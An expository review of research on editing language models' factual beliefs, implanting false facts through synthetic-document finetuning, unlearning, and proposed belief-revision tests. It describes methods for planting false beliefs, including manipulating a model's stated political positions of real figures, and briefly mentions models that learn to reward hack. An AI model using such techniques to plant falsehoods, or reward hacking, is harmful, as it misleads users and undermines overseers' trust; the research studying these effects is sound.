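Some edits do not determine which other beliefs should change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding the claim that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. In the terms of belief revision, the edit specifies what to add but not a priority ordering, which would determine which existing beliefs to give up first.

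Edits also don't include the reason for the change. If an engineer edits a model to believe that the Space Needle is in London, the edit doesn't indicate whether this is a revision, because everyone was wrong about the tower's location, or an update, because someone has moved it. The tower was once in Seattle only if the edit is an update.

Hase and colleagues avoided these difficulties by building an artificial world in which the right response was calculable. They generated sentences from 100,000 facts about real people and things, in which some properties made others more likely. Where people studied, for example, affected their probable occupation. They trained a small transformer on the sentences, then edited one fact at a time by further training of a very restricted kind. An exact Bayesian reasoner received the same sentences and the same new evidence. The table gives the share of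 answers on which the transformer agreed with the reasoner, for edits that should have changed a second answer about the same subject:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The fact that should change with it | 97% | 1% |
| Same property, different subject | 91% | 90% |
| Different property, different subject | 98% | 98% |

The edits barely changed beliefs about other subjects, but nearly all of the beliefs that should have changed as a result also stayed the same. In one case, an edit changed the model's answer about which university a woman had attended. The new university made politics her most likely occupation, but the model's answer about her job did not change.

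The transformer had only 83 million parameters and was bad at logic even before editing. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation should have added up to 1, but the sum was off by 0.22 on average, and editing barely changed this. Some of the failure may therefore be due to the model rather than the editing method, and a larger model might do better. Still, the experiment shows that a high score for preserving unrelated beliefs is not enough to show that an edit worked, because an edit that changes only one answer will easily score high.

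### Teaching edits to spread

*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) describes a method that aims to teach a model a new fact so that it can also answer questions that depend on that fact. After learning that Keir Starmer is the British prime minister, for example, the model should be able to say which year the prime minister was born. When a model trains on a new fact, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight. The method trains a second network to modify this gradient so that the edited model can answer the dependent questions too.

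Researchers tested PropMEND, an editing method, on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They used RippleEdit, a dataset that separates questions whose answers should change after an edit from those whose answers should not. In nearly a third of the questions about an edit's consequences, the answer appeared word for word in the new fact, so a model could succeed by copying. On the remaining consequence questions, the model scored 9.2% before editing, 12.7% with the best earlier editing method, and 22.4% with PropMEND. With PropMEND, the model's score on questions that the edit should not affect did not fall.

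Putting the new fact in the prompt also scored 22.4%. So a model that can use a fact in its prompt may be unable to use it after an ordinary edit to its weights. The scores were low partly because the model knew so little, since it can't name the prime minister's siblings if it never learned who they are. Liu, Durrett and Choi therefore built a second dataset around well-known places and people. On that dataset, their method scored 64.0% on familiar kinds of question, but only 17.7% when both the relations and the entities were new to the second network. The second network had learned to spread certain kinds of change better than it had learned to revise beliefs in general.

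### Giving the right answer for the wrong reason

A model can also produce the new answer without having learned the new fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested nine editing methods in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025). In one example, they edited a model to give English instead of French as the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux. When given the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited model still continued with "English".

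After AlphaEdit had made 2,000 such edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer to 95.6% of plain prompts and 73.1% of negated ones. A model edited with a sentence saying what someone's native language was *not* still gave that language 83.0% of the time when asked what the person's native language was. The edits apparently linked a name to a word, largely regardless of the sentence that connected them.

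Language models have long had trouble with negation, so some of these errors may not come from editing. An unedited model might complete the negated sentence with "French", and comparing it with the edited model would show how much of the error the edit caused. The failure also wasn't universal, since AlphaEdit's figure for negated prompts was only 4.2% on one of the four datasets.

A true-or-false test avoids the problem of negation. After being edited with AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 86.0% of direct questions but labeled the same facts true only 31.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In most cases, the model rejected an answer that it gave when asked directly.

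Cao, Yin and colleagues found a similar split in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026), where they tried to reverse what models believed about the political positions of 261 public figures. After they used ROME to edit a Mistral model, it said that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to own guns, but then cited her work on a bill to ban assault weapons. The edit had changed the model's conclusion but not the evidence it cited. An edited Llama 3.1 8B picked the new position 94.5% of the time in multiple-choice questions, but 33.0% of the time when it had to discuss the evidence first.

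The same edits badly damaged other beliefs. Cao, Yin and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 2, with 2 for the right position and consistent evidence. After a ROME edit, Llama's average score fell from 1.73 to 0.08 for the same person's other positions, and from 1.74 to 0.75 for other people's positions on the same issue. ROME's formula helps to explain why the first drop was larger. The key comes from the person's name, so a new value can affect everything the model recalls about that person, while other people have different keys.

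They also made the edits more convincing by asking the edited model for evidence of the new position, then editing it again with both the position and the invented evidence. This raised the score for the edited position from 0.99 to 1.64, but the score for the person's other positions only rose from 0.08 to 0.29. Spreading a belief to its evidence and keeping it from changing unrelated beliefs seem to be largely separate problems.

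### Whether there is a belief to edit

Hase and colleagues (2024) list twelve open problems with model editing, and four of them question whether language models have editable beliefs at all.

A model may simulate many speakers instead of having views of its own. An edit might then change what one simulated speaker believes and not another. The conversations in which Gemma's truth direction reversed make this a reasonable worry. Or a model may be more like a database, which stores what people put into it without aiming at truth or consistency. Developers would then be responsible for keeping the contents consistent. Hase and colleagues reply that training on human ratings rewards truthful and consistent answers to some extent, though nobody knows how far this training gives a model beliefs.

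Another problem is that models may never have learned how to revise a belief. Training rewards a model for predicting a fixed body of text, and never requires it to take in a new fact and adjust the rest of what it knows. There is little reason to expect a few more steps of the same training, on a sentence about Beyoncé's latest album, to make the model revise its beliefs rationally. This is the most serious of the four problems for selective change, because it applies even to a model that has stable beliefs.

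A model can express 80% confidence in an answer by giving it a probability of 0.8, or by generating the sentence "I am 80% sure" with a probability of 1. An engineer who raises the probability of the answer may not change the confidence the model states in words.

### Training on invented documents

The most thorough test of implanted beliefs is *Believe It or Not* (October 2025), by Slocum, Minder and colleagues. They tried to make models believe 24 false facts of four kinds:

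| Kind of falsehood | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| A recent event that the training data contradicts | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| An egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

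For each fact, researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. These descriptions settled many questions that changing the fact alone leaves open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity worked differently.

They then tried three methods, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, and they used the most effective one. For direct editing, they split the description into single claims and applied AlphaEdit to each. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

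To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks that involved the fact only indirectly. For example, they asked a model that believed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training did well, except with egregiously false facts. Direct editing did poorly throughout, often getting one aspect of the fact across without producing a coherent belief. However, the editing method, AlphaEdit, was designed for single facts, so long descriptions put it at a disadvantage.

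To test how robust the beliefs were, the researchers told the models that someone had trained them on something false, asked them to find the errors in a text that supported the false fact, and had Claude argue against them over four turns. Beliefs from prompting tended to collapse, while those from document training mostly survived, again except for some egregious ones. Giving a reasoning model more time to think made little difference.

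The remaining tests used the model's activations. A standard truth probe usually classified facts implanted by prompting or document training as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, some of which they had also implanted. It detected most of the falsehoods, but none of the invented events set after the training data ended and only two of the five recent ones that the training data contradicted. Detection does not prove that the model disbelieved an implanted fact, because the probe may have responded to the unusually large number of words expressing surprise in the invented documents.

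These results are the best evidence so far that training can give a model a new belief that it also reasons from. They partly address the worry that models never learned to revise beliefs, since training on varied documents changed answers about consequences that single edits left unchanged. Training on paraphrases of the description worked nearly as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but much less well when they asked about indirect consequences.

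The tests provide less evidence about whether unrelated beliefs stayed the same. Without the ordinary web text and a special marker at the start of each document, the models brought up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. These precautions reduced the problem, but the main experiments measured how deeply the models held the new belief, not everything else the training might have changed.

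Later studies suggest some limits. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to believe whatever facts appeared in a tagged part of its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model gave up these beliefs more easily in an argument than beliefs learned from training on documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reused several of Slocum and colleagues' tests on models that had learned new beliefs about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model. Those beliefs did not prevent the wider misbehavior that can follow when models learn to reward hack.

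### Does the resistance amount to a priority ordering?

Implausible facts were harder to implant. Before training the model on the false facts, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability it assigned to each one relative to the true fact. This accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. Adding more training documents helped most with the egregious errors. The pattern resembles entrenchment, because a believer should be slower to give up the law of gravity than a piece of golf news.

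But a priority ordering also has to settle conflicts between beliefs, as in the Tweety example, not just make some beliefs hard to change. To test for this, researchers could measure how many documents it takes to overturn each of two beliefs separately, then train the model on a claim that conflicts with the two together but with neither alone. If the model then lost the belief that took fewer documents to overturn, that would be good evidence of an ordering.

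An ordering of beliefs by entrenchment also has to be consistent. If A implies B, then B must be at least as entrenched as A, and "A and B" should be as easy to give up as the less entrenched of the two. Slocum and colleagues didn't test either condition.

Two of their findings count against a clear priority ordering of beliefs. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Under a priority ordering, a model should either keep an entrenched belief or give it up, but here that depended on the question. The apparent credibility of the documents' sources also made almost no difference, although a rational believer would give up an entrenched belief more readily for a good source than for a bad one. The resistance to change probably reflects how strongly the original training supported a claim.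 Differences in that support could provide a basis for a priority ordering, but nobody has shown that models use them that way.

### Unlearning as contraction

Schrems would have accepted the removal of his date of birth instead of a correction. Computer scientists call this kind of removal unlearning. It is the counterpart of contraction, so it should leave the model with no belief about the date.

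ROME in its usual form can't remove a belief without replacing it, because it needs a new object to put in place of the old one. Hase and colleagues (2023) also considered a variant called Fact Erasure, which aims to remove a fact instead of overwriting it. But lowering the probability of the old answer can easily go too far. Suppose ChatGPT gives a 90% probability to a certain date as Schrems's birthday. Someone with no idea when he was born would give each day of the year a probability of about 1 in 365, or 0.27%. If training lowers the probability of the old date to 0.0001%, the model becomes confident that he was *not* born on that day, so training has replaced the old belief with its opposite. Someone could even work out the date, since it would be the one day the model almost never guessed.

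The old belief can also come back without any new evidence for it, as often happens with overwritten facts. Cao, Yin and colleagues found that edited models tended to return to a politician's real position when a user challenged the new one. With one method, the average score for the edited position fell from 1.00 to 0.48. The model that mentioned the assault weapons bill had also kept information that pointed to the old answer.

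Edits can leave traces in the weights too. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the simple form of ROME's update can reveal which layer someone edited, and how the edited matrix can help identify the relation that changed. ROME adds a matrix to a layer's weight matrix, so anyone who worked out exactly what it added could subtract it to restore the original weights.

All of this evidence concerns replaced facts. It shows that an old belief can survive an edit that looks successful, which is a good reason to distrust a model's "I don't know". It doesn't settle whether facts also survive methods designed to erase them. To test that, researchers could take a model after unlearning, train it on a few harmless facts about the same person, and check whether the old date reappeared.

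### Two tests from the logic of belief revision

Tests based on the Levi and Harper identities would be stronger, because they would compare whole sets of beliefs instead of single answers. No published study appears to have run either test on a language model, so both are proposals here.

The Levi identity equates revision with contraction followed by expansion. Researchers could test it on two copies of a model that has the wrong birth date for Schrems. They would teach one copy the right date directly, and make the other unlearn the wrong date before teaching it the right one. They would then ask both copies the same few hundred questions about his age, his career, other campaigners and unrelated subjects. If the identity holds, the copies should give the same answers.

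The researchers can't expect exact agreement, because even two copies trained in the same way will differ a little. They would therefore need several copies from each procedure, to test whether copies from different procedures differ more than copies from the same one. They would also have to change one fact at a time, because the identities apply to single sentences, whereas editing methods often change a hundred facts at once.

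A model could pass the test for bad reasons. If the unlearning did nothing, the two procedures would be equivalent and the copies would agree, so the researchers would have to check after the first step that the model had no belief about the date. Both procedures could destroy the same unrelated beliefs, as full meet revision does, so the researchers would also have to compare the copies with the original model.

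For the Harper identity, suppose a model believes that a lawyer called Ada Berg was born in Graz. Researchers would make one copy unlearn this and train another on documents that deny it without naming a different birthplace. The copy that has unlearned the belief should keep only those original beliefs that also survive in the other copy:

| Belief of the original model | After learning that she was not born in Graz | After unlearning that she was |
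|---|---|---|
| She was born in Graz | Rejects it | Has no view |
| She was not born in Vienna | Has no view | Should have no view |
| She was born in Austria | Keeps it | Should keep it |
| She is a lawyer | Keeps it | Should keep it |

The middle column depends on the model's priorities. A different model might also give up the belief that she was born in Austria, in which case unlearning should remove that belief too. The test would therefore show whether an unlearning method matches the model's priorities, even if nobody knew them in advance.

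Failing the Levi test would be more serious than failing the Harper test, because the Harper identity depends on the disputed recovery postulate. Either failure could have happened because the unlearning method is crude, the teaching method does too much damage, or the model has no stable priorities for the two methods to share. Trying several methods on the same model would help distinguish these explanations.

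Researchers could run a version of the Levi test in conversation, which would take less work. They would tell a model something, then either contradict that statement directly or withdraw it before saying the opposite. *AGM-Bench* found that models kept relying on withdrawn information, so the withdrawal itself might fail. But this would test only active judgments, and a model could pass while its weights still favored the old belief.
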